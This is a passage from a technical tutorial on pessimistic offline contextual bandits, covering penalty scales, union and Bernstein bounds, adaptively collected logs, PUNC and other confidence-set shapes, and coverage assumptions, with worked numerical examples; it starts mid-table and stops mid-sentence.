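| $\beta$ | Misses $A$ when $A$ is best, $\theta^*=(0.5,\,0.1)$ | Misses $C$ when $C$ is best, $\theta^*=(0.5,\,0.7)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 35% | 30% |
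| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 87% |
| 4.46 | about 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% |

With $\beta=1$ and $A$ best, the condition behind the central inequality holds for all three actions in only about half of the datasets, but the learner picks $A$ in 90% of them. Errors that break the condition often leave the ranking unchanged. With $\beta=4.46$, the learner errs far less often than the theorem's 5% limit, but the tradeoff is that it almost never finds the better action in the last column.

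The theorem's value of $\beta$, 4.46, is safe under its assumptions but is not a recommended setting, and 0.89 is a bound on regret, not a forecast. A learner that uses a smaller $\beta$ loses the guarantee but may make better decisions. More data on $B$ also narrow the gap, but a larger $\beta$ requires more of them. If $C$ is best and the estimates equal the true values, the learner needs three records of $B$ to prefer $C$ with $\beta=1$, and 23 with $\beta$ from the formula.

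The regret bound improves steadily as records of $A$ are added. With 10,000 records instead of 99, $\beta$ rises from 4.46 to 5.07, but the width of $A$ falls from 0.10 to 0.01, so the bound drops from 0.89 to 0.10.

The constants $S$ and $\lambda$ also affect $\beta$. Assuming $\|\theta^*\|\le5$ instead of 1 (that is, $S=5$) would raise $\beta$ to 8.46. With $S=1$, a ridge constant of $\lambda=0.1$ gives $\beta=4.36$, and $\lambda=10$ gives 6.10. The data cannot confirm $S$ in directions they do not cover, so $S$ has to be assumed, as realizability does.

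### A union bound when the log is fixed

The ellipsoid accounts for errors in every direction, but the learner compares only a limited number of actions. Suppose the recorded actions did not depend on earlier rewards and the noise is independent across records. Then, given the recorded contexts and actions, the noise part of one prediction, $\phi(x,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}z$, is a sum of independent noise terms with fixed weights. It is sub-Gaussian with constant at most $R\,w(x,a)$, so it is below $R\,w(x,a)\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

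For $K$ predictions, allow each a failure probability of $\delta/K$. The chance that any of them fails is at most the sum, $\delta$, which is the union bound. This gives

$$\beta=R\sqrt{2\log\frac{2K}{\delta}}+\sqrt{\lambda}\,S .$$

$\beta$ no longer depends on the dimension. For the three actions, it falls only from 4.46 to 4.09, because the problem has just two dimensions. The reduction is larger when there are 100 dimensions and 10,000 records spread evenly over them, with unit noise and $\lambda=1$. The noise part of $\beta$ is then 21.6 for the ellipsoid, 4.6 for a union bound over 1,000 predictions, and 5.9 for a union bound over a million.

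Li and colleagues make these assumptions, treating the recorded contexts and actions as fixed and the rewards as independent. When each combination of context and action has its own feature, the penalty needs a factor of only $\sqrt{\log(SA/\delta)}$, where $S$ is the number of contexts and $A$ is the number of actions. With fifty contexts and twenty actions, there are 1,000 features, and a factor of $\sqrt{1000}$ would make the penalty larger than necessary.

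Even with infinitely many possible contexts, a guarantee on expected regret only needs $K$ to be the number of actions in one context. For a single future context that is independent of the log, the penalty covers all $K$ actions with probability at least $1-\delta$. If mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, the failures add at most $\delta$ to the bound on expected regret, as before. For a guarantee that holds in all contexts at once, either $K$ must be the number of context-action pairs or the penalty must be based on the ellipsoid.

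*Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2022) uses a union bound where each action is an ordered list, such as a page of search results. Twenty items can form about 1.9 million ordered lists of five. In the paper's click models, a list's value rises with the appeal of each item on it, so lower bounds on the appeal of the twenty items give lower bounds on the value of all the lists at once.

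The features of the case being predicted must not depend on the noise in the log. This holds for a future patient whose file is unrelated to past patients' outcomes, but it fails if an analyst uses the recorded rewards to choose which case to predict. The ellipsoid still covers that case because it bounds the error in all directions at once. In multi-step problems, the same difficulty arises inside the algorithm because the regression target is itself estimated from the data.

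### Logs that react to their own results

Many logs do not meet the union bound's requirement that actions be chosen independently of the observed rewards. For example, a hospital may stop using a drug after a bad first result, and a website may run a learning algorithm that shifts traffic to whatever has received clicks so far.

In a small example, a drug has mean reward 0 with standard normal noise. The doctors try it once, stop if the result is negative, and otherwise try it once more. A bad first result is therefore the only one recorded, while a good first result is averaged with a second. The average recorded reward has expectation $-0.20$, although each reward on its own is unbiased. Given the number of times the drug appears, the noise no longer has mean zero, so the fixed-design argument fails.

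The bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues still holds under this dependence. It requires only that each action be chosen before its reward is observed and that the noise be sub-Gaussian given the past. The three authors remark that several earlier papers overlooked the dependence and made mistakes because of it.

According to Lattimore's *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates*, adaptively collected data in general require an extra factor that grows with the dimension. The proof considers two equally likely cases. The parameter is zero in the first, while in the second its first coordinate is 1 and the rest are random. The rule that chooses actions keeps adjusting the first feature so that the current estimate of the parameter in the second case also predicts a reward of zero. The data then never change the odds between the two cases, and the best guess for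 the first coordinate remains one half. When the other features cover their directions evenly, the error of even the best estimator, measured in squared widths, is of order $d\log(n/d)$ after time $n$. With a fixed design it would be a constant. The theorem is for a continuous-time model, and experiments suggest the same result in discrete time.

*Statistical Limits of Adaptive Linear Models* (2023) describes a related lower bound for estimating a single coordinate, which includes the extra factor of $d$. *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (2021) proves a lower bound on the width of any single-direction confidence interval that stays valid when data are collected adaptively. It also notes that its worst-case bound on the squared error fails when $d=1$.

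These constructions use a rule designed to mislead the statistician, and few hospitals or websites collect data that way. Still, someone who knows only that a learning algorithm produced the log cannot justify using the union bound. Whether the smaller $\beta$ is valid depends on the history of the behaviour policy, so that history is worth finding out.

A log may also be out of date because the parameter has changed since the data were collected. Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits*, allow this change to differ by direction. They start from old data whose actions were fixed in advance and use the ellipsoid formula with $\lambda=1$. If $M$ is a matrix with large values in the stable directions and $\rho$ limits the total change, the error for an action grows by at most $\rho\sqrt{\phi^\top M^{-1}\phi}$. More old records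 shrink the width $w$ but not this extra term. Both $M$ and $\rho$ have to come from outside knowledge or newer data, and if $\rho$ is too small, the old data are at most a useful starting point.

### Widths that use the noise variance

The constant $R$ describes the worst noise the analyst thinks possible, and actual noise is often much smaller. For clicks, $R=1/2$ is safe, but if 2% of readers click, the standard deviation is only 0.14.

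A Bernstein-style bound uses the variance $\sigma^2$ directly. For the average of $n$ independent rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{3n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, whereas the bound that uses only the range, due to Hoeffding, is $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. For a 2% click rate, 1,000 records and $\delta=0.05$, these come to 0.013 and 0.043. With a single record they come to 1.61 and 1.36, so knowing the variance does not help where data are scarcest. In practice the learner also has to estimate $\sigma^2$, which widens the interval further.

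In a linear model, the regression can account for variance by dividing each record's features and reward by its noise level $\sigma_i$. This gives less noisy records more weight and changes the design matrix to $\lambda I+\sum_i\sigma_i^{-2}\phi_i\phi_i^\top$. An algorithm in *Breaking the Total Variance Barrier* (2026) does this for a learner that receives the noise variance along with each reward, but few logs include that variance. In *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation*, Yin, Duan and colleagues (2022) estimate the variances in a multi-step problem. They use half the data for this and the other half for the regression, so that the weights are independent of the noise they multiply. Their analysis also assumes that the data cover every feature direction. Chen and colleagues report that in pessimistic Q-learning, a multi-step method, a Bernstein-style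 penalty reduces the data needed by a factor equal to the effective horizon (roughly the number of future steps that matter) once the target error is small enough.

Until recently, an analyst with an adaptive log and noise of unknown variance had to use the worst-case $R$ or assume more. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (Martinez-Taboada, Gonzalez and Ramdas, 2025) extends self-normalised bounds for vectors to Bernstein-type noise conditions. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada, 2026) constructs ellipsoids that adapt to the observed noise. The ellipsoids are valid for any rule that chooses each action before seeing its reward. The analyst must know a bound on the features and a sub-Gaussian constant, which may be a large overestimate, but does not need a bound on $\|\theta^*\|$.

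These ellipsoids become as small as the classical large-sample ones only if the average design matrix and its noise-weighted version both converge to nonsingular limits. In two dimensions at 95% confidence, the classical cutoff is 2.45 true standard deviations, compared with $3.46R$ in the three-action example. Lattimore's lower bound is consistent with this, because the rule in that construction increasingly avoids one direction, which makes the limit singular.

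The gains at realistic sample sizes are moderate. In simulations of the simpler problem of estimating one mean from 1,000 observations, the intervals of Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada were 0.77 times as wide as the standard ones when the true standard deviation was half the assumed constant, and 0.63 times as wide when it was a quarter. They were slightly wider than the standard ones when the constant equaled the true standard deviation. The paper proves no new regret bound, but any valid ellipsoid gives a valid penalty for the central inequality.

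### Choosing $\beta$ without live tests

The theoretical $\beta$ is usually too cautious, so practitioners tune it, and in the offline setting they have to use the logged data to do so.

One way is to set aside part of the log, compute a policy for each of several values of $\beta$ on the rest, and estimate the value of each policy on the $M$ records set aside. If $\mu(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the behaviour policy took action $a$ in context $x$, the inverse-propensity estimate is

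$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_i=\pi(x_i)\}}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i .$$

Inverse propensity weighting estimates a new policy's value from the records in which that policy would have chosen the logged action, giving more weight to actions the behaviour policy rarely took. The estimate is unbiased if the behaviour policy is fixed, its action probabilities are known, and it sometimes takes every action the new policy would take. The method does not assume a linear reward, so it is a useful check on the linear model.

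The estimate is least reliable for small values of $\beta$, because those lead to policies that take actions that are rare in the log. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 with mean one half, and there are 10,000 held-out records. The standard error is 0.006 for a policy that always takes an action with $\mu=0.9$, and 0.071 for one that always takes an action with $\mu=0.01$. Action $C$ in the example never occurs in the log, so no number of held-out records would help.

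Picking the $\beta$ with the highest held-out estimate also brings back the optimizer's curse, now over perhaps ten candidates. It is safer to subtract a multiple of the standard error from each estimate before comparing them, and to estimate the winner's value on a third split of the log. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (Girard, Bibaut and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar criterion to choose the policy itself, combining an inverse-propensity estimate with capped weights and a variance penalty. Its learner continues to collect data, and its confidence bounds remain valid under that adaptive collection without assuming realizability.

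A prior distribution can also be used to set the penalty. Consider a news article shown once and clicked. At $\delta=0.05$, Hoeffding's lower bound on its click rate is negative and therefore uninformative. If all click rates were equally plausible beforehand, there is now a 2.5% chance that the rate is below 0.16. If the prior instead has a mean of 10% and the weight of ten earlier showings, there is a 2.5% chance that the rate is below 0.03. Cief and colleagues fit the prior to the log by choosing the one that makes the click counts of all items most probable, which is called empirical Bayes. In their experiments on four ranking datasets, pessimistic methods outperformed both inverse-propensity methods and greedy ones. Fitting the prior this way assumes that the items are drawn from a common distribution, and a bad prior biases the bounds.

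Models more complicated than ridge regression may have no formula for the width. The bootstrap draws $N$ records from the log with replacement, refits the model, repeats this many times and uses the spread of the predictions as the width. The spread reflects the actual noise in the data, but it can fail badly where data are scarce. If an action has its own feature and occurs once, about 37% of the resamples omit it and the others contain only copies of its one reward, so the spread does not reflect the noise in that reward. In a feature direction absent from the log, every ridge refit estimates zero, so the spread is zero even though uncertainty is greatest there.

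An ensemble of randomised fits avoids this problem. Each member adds fresh normal noise with standard deviation $R$ to the recorded rewards, and shrinks its weights towards a random vector with variance $R^2/\lambda$ in each coordinate instead of towards zero. For ridge regression, the standard deviation of the members' predictions is then exactly $R\,w(x,a)$. Ensembles of neural networks use a similar idea, but lack this exact result. All of these methods give a width, but the learner still has to choose how many widths to subtract.

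If $\beta$ is too small, the learned policy concentrates on actions with few records and earns far less than predicted, as with the greedy choice of $C$ in the example. A valid $\beta$ keeps the learned policy's penalised value at or below its true value, so a held-out estimate of the true value that is clearly below the penalised value means that $\beta$ is too small or that the linear model is wrong.

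When $\beta$ is too large, the penalty outweighs the estimated rewards. With one feature per action, a large enough $\beta$ makes the policy select the most frequent action in the log. In a general linear model, it can also favour actions with short feature vectors, such as very small doses, because these have small widths whatever the data. One test is to shuffle the recorded rewards and train again. If the policy hardly changes, the widths are determining its choices. At $\beta=4.46$ in the example, $C$ would need an estimate above 1.86 to overtake $A$, but no mean reward can exceed 1.

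It also helps to compute the values of $\beta$ at which the choice changes. In the example, it changes only at about 0.92, so a learner doesn't need to decide between 1 and 4.46, since both lead to $A$. Tuning matters in contexts where the choice changes within the plausible range of $\beta$, and there a doctor or an editor might reasonably be asked to decide.

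## Choosing the form of the penalty

So far, the learner has subtracted $\beta\,w(x,a)$ from the estimated reward of each action in each context. Because regret is an average over future contexts, the learner could instead estimate the value of a whole policy and subtract a single penalty from that. This penalty is usually smaller, but searching for the best policy is harder.

### Penalising actions or whole policies

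Write $\bar\phi(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}[\phi(x,\pi(x))]$ for the average feature vector of a policy. With a linear reward, $V(\pi)=\bar\phi(\pi)^\top\theta^*$, so these $d$ numbers are all the learner needs to know about a policy. The two penalised values are

$$\hat V_{\text{point}}(\pi)=\bar\phi(\pi)^\top\hat\theta-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[w(x,\pi(x))\big],\qquad \hat V_{\text{avg}}(\pi)=\bar\phi(\pi)^\top\hat\theta-\beta\,\|\bar\phi(\pi)\|_{\Lambda^{-1}} .$$

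Both are worst-case values over the confidence ellipsoid, which we call $\mathcal C$:

$$\hat V_{\text{point}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\inf_{\theta\in\mathcal C}\phi(x,\pi(x))^\top\theta\Big],\qquad \hat V_{\text{avg}}(\pi)=\inf_{\theta\in\mathcal C}\bar\phi(\pi)^\top\theta .$$

The pointwise form uses a separate worst-case parameter for each context, as Li and colleagues note of Jin and colleagues' rule, while the policy-level form uses one parameter for all contexts. Only one parameter is true, so the pointwise form guards against combinations of errors that cannot occur together. Jensen's inequality also shows that the policy-level penalty is no larger, since the length of an average vector is at most the average length and therefore $\|\bar\phi(\pi)\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}\le\mathbb{E}[w(x,\pi(x))]$. If the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$, neither form overestimates any policy, and the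 steps of the central inequality bound the regret of the policy-level rule by $2\beta\|\bar\phi(\pi^*)\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$.

For example, suppose a clinic can give a drug to younger patients, older patients, both or neither, and the two groups are equally common. Treating a younger patient has features $(1,-0.5)$ and treating an older one $(1,0.5)$. Not treating has features $(0,0)$ and reward 0. The design matrix is diagonal with entries 100 and 4, as in the three-action example, the estimated weights are $(0.2,\,0)$, and $\beta=1$.

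| Policy | Estimated value | After pointwise penalty | After policy-level penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat one group only | 0.10 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Treat everybody | 0.20 | −0.07 | 0.10 |

The pointwise rule treats nobody, because the width for each group is 0.27 and the estimated benefit is only 0.20. The policy-level rule treats everybody. The data contain little information about the effect of age, but any error in the age weight that overstates the benefit for one group understates it equally for the other, so the error cancels in the average.

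That cancellation depends on the mix of patients. Suppose the true weights are $(0.15,-0.4)$, which lie inside the ellipsoid. Treating everybody is then worth 0.15 per patient on average, but $-0.05$ for each older patient. If next year's patients are all older, the clinic would do better to treat nobody. The pointwise guarantee holds for every distribution of future contexts because the pointwise rule does not use $\rho$. The policy-level rule requires $\rho$, or at least a representative sample of future contexts.

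The pointwise rule is also easy to compute, since it only compares the available actions in each context. The policy-level rule has to choose the actions for all contexts together. In the table, for example, treating either group alone is worse than treating nobody, but treating both is best. With fifty contexts and twenty actions, there are about $10^{65}$ deterministic policies, too many to check one by one.

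Jensen's inequality compares the two forms at the same $\beta$, but they may not need the same $\beta$. When the union bound from the previous section applies, the pointwise rule can use a much smaller one. In the earlier example with 100 dimensions, averaging would have to shrink the width almost fivefold for a policy-level rule that relies on the ellipsoid to match the pointwise penalty.

### Confidence sets of other shapes

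An ellipsoid is only one possible set of plausible parameters. Li and colleagues study a whole family, using ordinary least squares (ridge regression with $\lambda=0$), a log with fixed contexts and actions, and noise with $R=1$. They first rescale the parameter error to $u=\Lambda^{1/2}(\theta^*-\hat\theta)$. Each of the $d$ coordinates of $u$ is then sub-Gaussian with constant 1, however unevenly the data cover the original features. A union bound over the coordinates shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, none of them exceeds

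$$t=\sqrt{2\log(d/\delta)} .$$

(Covering errors of both signs strictly requires $2d$ in place of $d$.) In the rescaled coordinates, the true parameter therefore lies in a cube that extends a distance $t$ from the estimate along each axis. The $\ell_p$ norm of $u$ is $\|u\|_p=(\sum_j|u_j|^p)^{1/p}$, and $\|u\|_\infty$ is the largest $|u_j|$. The confidence sets are

$$\Theta_p=\big\{\theta:\ \|\Lambda^{1/2}(\theta-\hat\theta)\|_p\le d^{1/p}\,t\big\},\qquad p\ge1 .$$

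A corner of the cube has $\ell_p$ norm $d^{1/p}t$, so the factor $d^{1/p}$ makes each set just large enough to contain the cube. At $p=\infty$ the set is the cube itself. At $p=2$ it is the ball through the corners, which reaches $\sqrt d$ times as far as the cube along each axis.

Each policy again gets its lowest value over the set. By Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, this is

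$$\hat V_p(\pi)=\bar\phi(\pi)^\top\hat\theta-d^{1/p}\,t\,\big\|\Lambda^{-1/2}\bar\phi(\pi)\big\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 ,$$

where the $\ell_q$ norm is called the dual of the $\ell_p$ norm. The rule $\hat\pi_p$ picks the policy with the highest $\hat V_p$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi_p)\le d^{1/p}\sqrt{8\log(d/\delta)}\;\big\|\Lambda^{-1/2}\bar\phi(\pi^*)\big\|_q .$$

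Every vector $v$ satisfies $\|v\|_1\le d^{1/p}\|v\|_q$, so $p=\infty$ minimizes this bound. Li and colleagues call the rule with $p=\infty$ PUNC, for "Pessimism via Uniform Norm Confidence".

The three-action example has only one context, so there is no averaging over contexts and only the shape of the set matters. With least squares instead of ridge regression, the width of $A$ is $1/\sqrt{99}$. With $\delta=0.05$, the guarantee against $A$ is about 0.77 at $p=2$ and 0.55 at $p=\infty$, and both rules choose $A$. (The earlier figure of 0.89 included an allowance for shrinkage, which least squares doesn't need.) These guarantees differ by a factor of $\sqrt2$, the largest possible in two dimensions, because $A$ lies on a coordinate axis. For $C$, which uses both coordinates, the guarantees are 3.58 and 2.84, which are uninformative because the regret cannot exceed 2.

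Part of PUNC's advantage comes from the way Li and colleagues size the sets. Their ball contains a whole cube, so it is larger than it needs to be. With normal noise we can compute the exact 95% sets, and the two guarantees against $A$ become 0.49 and 0.45. In 100 dimensions, the ball's published radius is 39 and its exact radius is 11.2. The exact ball's guarantee is then 3.5 times better than PUNC's if $\Lambda^{-1/2}\bar\phi(\pi^*)$ spreads evenly over the coordinates, and 2.9 times worse if it lies along one axis. The claim that PUNC dominates the family holds only up to logarithmic factors, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

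### Earlier rules as special cases

At $p=2$, the family contains Bellman-consistent pessimism, which Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) developed for multi-step problems and general function classes in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner keeps every reward function whose squared error on the log is close to the minimum, and gives each policy its lowest value under those functions. For linear functions, the excess squared error of $\theta$ is exactly $\|\Lambda^{1/2}(\theta-\hat\theta)\|_2^2$, so the functions it keeps form the ball $\Theta_2$. Li and colleagues also tighten Xie and colleagues' bound for this rule by replacing the average width on the right-hand side with the width of the average.

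When every context-action pair has its own feature, PUNC becomes the lower confidence bound rule that Rashidinejad and colleagues analysed. The entries of $\Lambda^{-1/2}\bar\phi(\pi)$ are then $\rho(x)/\sqrt{N(x,\pi(x))}$, where $N(x,a)$ counts the records of action $a$ in context $x$, and their $\ell_1$ norm is the sum

$$\sum_x\frac{\rho(x)}{\sqrt{N(x,\pi(x))}} .$$

The sum has one term per context, so the learner can minimise or trade off each term separately. In this case the pointwise and policy-level forms coincide, and PUNC is as easy to compute as a pointwise rule. At $p=2$ the penalty is the square root of a sum of squares, which doesn't split into separate terms for each context.

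This tabular case also shows that the confidence-set argument can lead to a larger penalty than necessary. With $S$ contexts and $A$ actions, it multiplies the penalty at $p=2$ by $\sqrt{SA}$. Li and colleagues prove that multiplying by $\sqrt S$ is enough, up to logarithmic factors. The corresponding confidence set is smaller and will usually not contain the true parameter, but the regret bound still holds because the smaller penalty keeps the learner from overestimating any policy.

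### Which shape is optimal

A small upper bound could still reflect a good proof more than a good rule. To find out what any rule can achieve, Li and colleagues fix $q$ and a number $L$, and consider all problems in which $\sqrt N\,\|\Lambda^{-1/2}\bar\phi(\pi^*)\|_q\le L$. They prove that for a suitable feature map, every learning rule has an expected regret of at least

$$c\,d^{1/p}\,\frac{L}{\sqrt N}$$

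on some problem in this class, where $c$ is a universal constant. The result requires $L\ge\sqrt8\,d^{1/q-1/2}$ and $N\ge d^{2/p}L^2$. The hard problems have about $d/2$ equally likely contexts with two actions each, one of which is rare in the log. No context shares features with another, so the learner faces $d/2$ separate two-armed problems.

The lower bound matches the guarantee for $\hat\pi_p$ up to a logarithmic factor, so each rule is nearly optimal for the class defined by its own dual norm. PUNC is nearly optimal for all of these classes at once, so a learner can use it without knowing which class the problem belongs to.

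To show that the other rules lack this property, Li and colleagues construct a problem in which only one context is difficult. In every other context, the log contains only the better action. In the difficult context, the better action makes up one in $9S^2$ of the records, or one in 22,500 when there are 50 contexts. The rule $\hat\pi_2$ multiplies its penalty by $\sqrt d$ to allow for errors in all coordinates together, even though only one coordinate matters here, so it rejects the rare action unless that action looks much better. With probability at least 1/4, $\hat\pi_p$ has a regret of order $d^{1/p+1/2}/\sqrt N$, compared with an expected regret of about $\sqrt{d\log d/N}$ for PUNC. At $p=2$ the difference is a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$. (The published proof uses the exponent $p$ in the penalty where the dual exponent $q$ belongs, but the same steps work with $q$.)

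The theorem assumes that $\hat\pi_p$ uses a penalty scale proportional to $d^{1/p}$, as required for its guarantee. A learner who uses a smaller scale can avoid the theorem's result but loses that guarantee. The theorem also requires at least $9d^3$ records, which is nine million for $d=100$.

Li and colleagues ran a simulation with $d=100$ to check whether the difference appears in practice. There is one context, and the learner may choose any feature vector of length one, so the best choice points along $\theta^*$. The recorded features are normal, with variance proportional to $1/i$ in direction $i$. In the aligned version, $\theta^*$ is the 20th coordinate vector. In the rotated version, a random rotation turns both the data and $\theta^*$. They ran PUNC, $\hat\pi_2$ and the greedy rule, and averaged the results over 100 trials.

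Rotation does not affect $\hat\pi_2$, because the $\ell_2$ norm does not depend on the choice of axes. Computed with the true feature covariance, the $\ell_1$ quantity in PUNC's bound is about 10 in the aligned version and typically about 81 in the rotated one. The corresponding quantity for $\hat\pi_2$, including the factor $\sqrt d$, is 102 in both. Li and colleagues conclude from the simulation that $\hat\pi_2$ fails to take advantage of the easier, aligned problem.

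PUNC's main weakness, which the experiment also shows and Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that its behaviour depends on the coordinate system. Rotating the axes of the three-action example by 45 degrees leaves the data and rewards unchanged but raises PUNC's guarantee against $A$ from 0.55 to 0.77, the same as for $p=2$. The axes have a clear meaning when there is one feature per action, but when the features come from a neural network, there may be no reason to prefer one set of axes to another. Li and colleagues consider choosing the most favourable rotation for each parameter, but this gives the ball again. They suggest that an algorithm might learn a good rotation from the data, and leave this to future work.

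They also stress that their optimality result concerns the hardest problem in each class and doesn't make PUNC the best rule for every problem. In one of their counterexamples, one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, and both appear equally often in the log. The gap between the arms is so large that choosing correctly is much easier than estimating the better arm's value, so the $\ell_1$ quantity overstates the difficulty.

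The bound on each coordinate of $u$ also requires a fixed log, so $p=2$ with the self-normalised ellipsoid is safer when a learning algorithm produced the data.

### Computing the policy-level rule

The search over $10^{65}$ policies becomes manageable if the learner may randomise between actions. *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill, 2021) gives a solution for $p=2$. Its method alternates between a critic, which evaluates the current policy pessimistically, and an actor, which improves it. The method is designed for multi-step problems, but the one-step case shows how it works.

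In round $t$, the critic finds the parameter in the ellipsoid that makes the current policy $\pi_t$ look worst. Without further constraints, this has a formula:

$$\theta_t=\hat\theta-\beta\,\frac{\Lambda^{-1}\bar\phi(\pi_t)}{\|\bar\phi(\pi_t)\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}} .$$

(In several steps, the critic has to solve a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem for which fast solvers exist.) The actor then shifts probability towards the actions that look good under $\theta_t$:

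$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_t(a\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,\phi(x,a)^\top\theta_t\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Starting from uniform probabilities, the policy depends only on the sum of the past $\theta_t$, so the computer stores $d$ numbers however many contexts there are. After $T$ rounds, the method returns a mixture that picks one of the $T$ policies at random.

In the clinic example, the first policy treats half of each group. Its average feature vector is $(0.5,\,0)$ and its worst parameter is $(0.1,\,0)$. Under that parameter, treatment is worth 0.1 to both groups, so the actor raises the probability of treating both. The age weight stays at zero in later rounds, and the method moves towards treating everybody.

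The guarantee combines two facts. If the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$, then $\bar\phi(\pi_t)^\top\theta_t\le V(\pi_t)$, and for any comparison policy $\pi$, $\bar\phi(\pi)^\top\theta_t\ge V(\pi)-2\beta\|\bar\phi(\pi)\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$. A standard result about exponential updates says that, averaged over the rounds, no fixed policy beats the actor by much under the parameters $\theta_t$. Together they give

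$$V(\pi)-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T V(\pi_t)\le 2\beta\,\|\bar\phi(\pi)\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}+4\sqrt{\frac{\log K}{T}}$$

for $K$ actions, provided that the estimated rewards stay between $-1$ and 1. Zanette and colleagues ensure this by limiting the length of the parameter. With twenty actions, 10,000 rounds bring the last term down to 0.07, and the number of contexts does not enter. More computation can make that term as small as desired, whereas only more data can reduce the first one.

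Li and colleagues expect the approach to extend to other values of $p$. In the one-step case, the critic for PUNC is just as simple. It moves every rescaled coordinate of the estimate by $t$ in whichever direction lowers the policy's value. For multi-step problems, the policy-level form also improves on pessimistic value iteration by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

Xie and colleagues had a similar computational problem because their exact rule requires a pessimistic evaluation of every policy. Their practical version uses the same kind of exponential update, but replaces the hard constraint with a multiple of the squared error, added to the critic's objective. For linear functions, their bound for this version shrinks like $N^{-1/3}$, compared with $N^{-1/2}$ for the exact rule, so halving the bound takes eight times as much data instead of four times as much.

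### Later refinements

Randomised policies can help statistically as well. *Is Offline Decision Making Possible with Only Few Samples?* (Zhang, Zhai and Zanette, 2024) simulates 10,000 arms with one recorded reward each. Half of the arms give rewards between 0.5 and 1.5, with mean 1, and the other half give normal rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Because every arm has one record, a pointwise penalty leaves the ranking unchanged, and the pessimistic rule picks the arm with the highest recorded reward, as the greedy rule does. That arm has mean 0, because the highest of the 5,000 normal rewards is usually about 1.8 and the other arms' rewards never exceed 1.5. Picking an arm uniformly at random gives an expected reward of 0.5.

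Averaging over 10,000 arms cuts the standard error from 0.5 to 0.005, so the log can give precise value estimates for some randomised policies even though its estimate for any one arm is imprecise. An ellipsoid over all such policies loses this advantage, because its radius grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$. Zhang and colleagues' method, TRUST, avoids this loss by considering only policies within some distance of the behaviour policy. For each distance, it simulates noise to find how much apparent improvement chance alone could produce, and subtracts that amount from the best estimated improvement. It then chooses the distance with the largest remainder. TRUST's policy earned 0.92 in the simulation, with a guaranteed value of about 0.6.

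TRUST's advantage in earned reward depends on the problem. In a second test with 1,000 arms, whose means rose evenly from 0 to 1, TRUST averaged 0.725 over eight runs, compared with 0.718 for the pointwise rule. TRUST was much more consistent: its worst run earned 0.658, while the pointwise rule's worst earned 0.239. The analysis of TRUST assumes that the noise is normal with a known variance, or at least a known bound on it, and that the arms share no features.

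Chandak, Tkachuk and colleagues (2026) give a related refinement for linear models in *Gaussian-Width Bounds for Offline-to-Online Linear Bandits*, a paper on learners that start with a log and then experiment. They show that the error bound from the usual ellipsoid analysis grows with the total number of directions $d$, even when the log leaves only a few uncertain. Suppose there are 100 directions, of which three have a design-matrix entry of 4 and the rest have 10,000. With normal noise of variance one, the ellipsoid argument gives a bound of about $0.5\times\sqrt{100}=5$ on the largest prediction error for a feature vector of length one. The average of that largest error is at most $\sqrt{3/4+97/10{,}000}=0.87$. Chandak and colleagues use such calculations to reduce regret during experimentation. Subtracting 0.87 from every action's estimated reward would not change a purely offline learner's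 choice, so that learner needs a bound that varies with the policy, as in TRUST.

Other recent methods apply policy-level penalties without a linear reward model. *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism* (2023) starts from an inverse-propensity estimate of each policy's loss and adds a penalty that makes the bound valid for all policies in a finite class at once. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) derives lower bounds on policy values from betting strategies and picks the policy with the highest bound. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) estimates the whole distribution of rewards under each policy rather than only the average, so that a hospital could, for instance, give extra weight to its worst outcomes. The paper's regret bound again depends only on the uncertainty about the best policy.

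## What the dataset must cover

The central inequality bounds the regret against a policy $\pi$ by $2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}[w(x,\pi(x))]$ whenever the penalty is large enough. It holds even if the log contains no record of the actions $\pi$ would take, but the widths may then be so large that the bound is useless. In the three-action example, more records of $A$ tighten the bound against $A$ but not against $C$.

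Any claim that regret falls like $1/\sqrt N$ depends on an assumption about coverage, which is how well the data represent the actions a given policy would take.

### From widths to rates

Let $\Sigma_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}[\phi(x,\pi(x))\phi(x,\pi(x))^\top]$ be the feature covariance of policy $\pi$ (without subtracting the mean). Suppose that for some number $c>0$,

$$\Lambda\succeq c\,N\,\Sigma_\pi ,$$

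which means that $u^\top\Lambda u\ge cN\,u^\top\Sigma_\pi u$ for every vector $u$. Roughly, the log is at least as informative about $\pi$ as $cN$ records collected by following $\pi$ itself. Then

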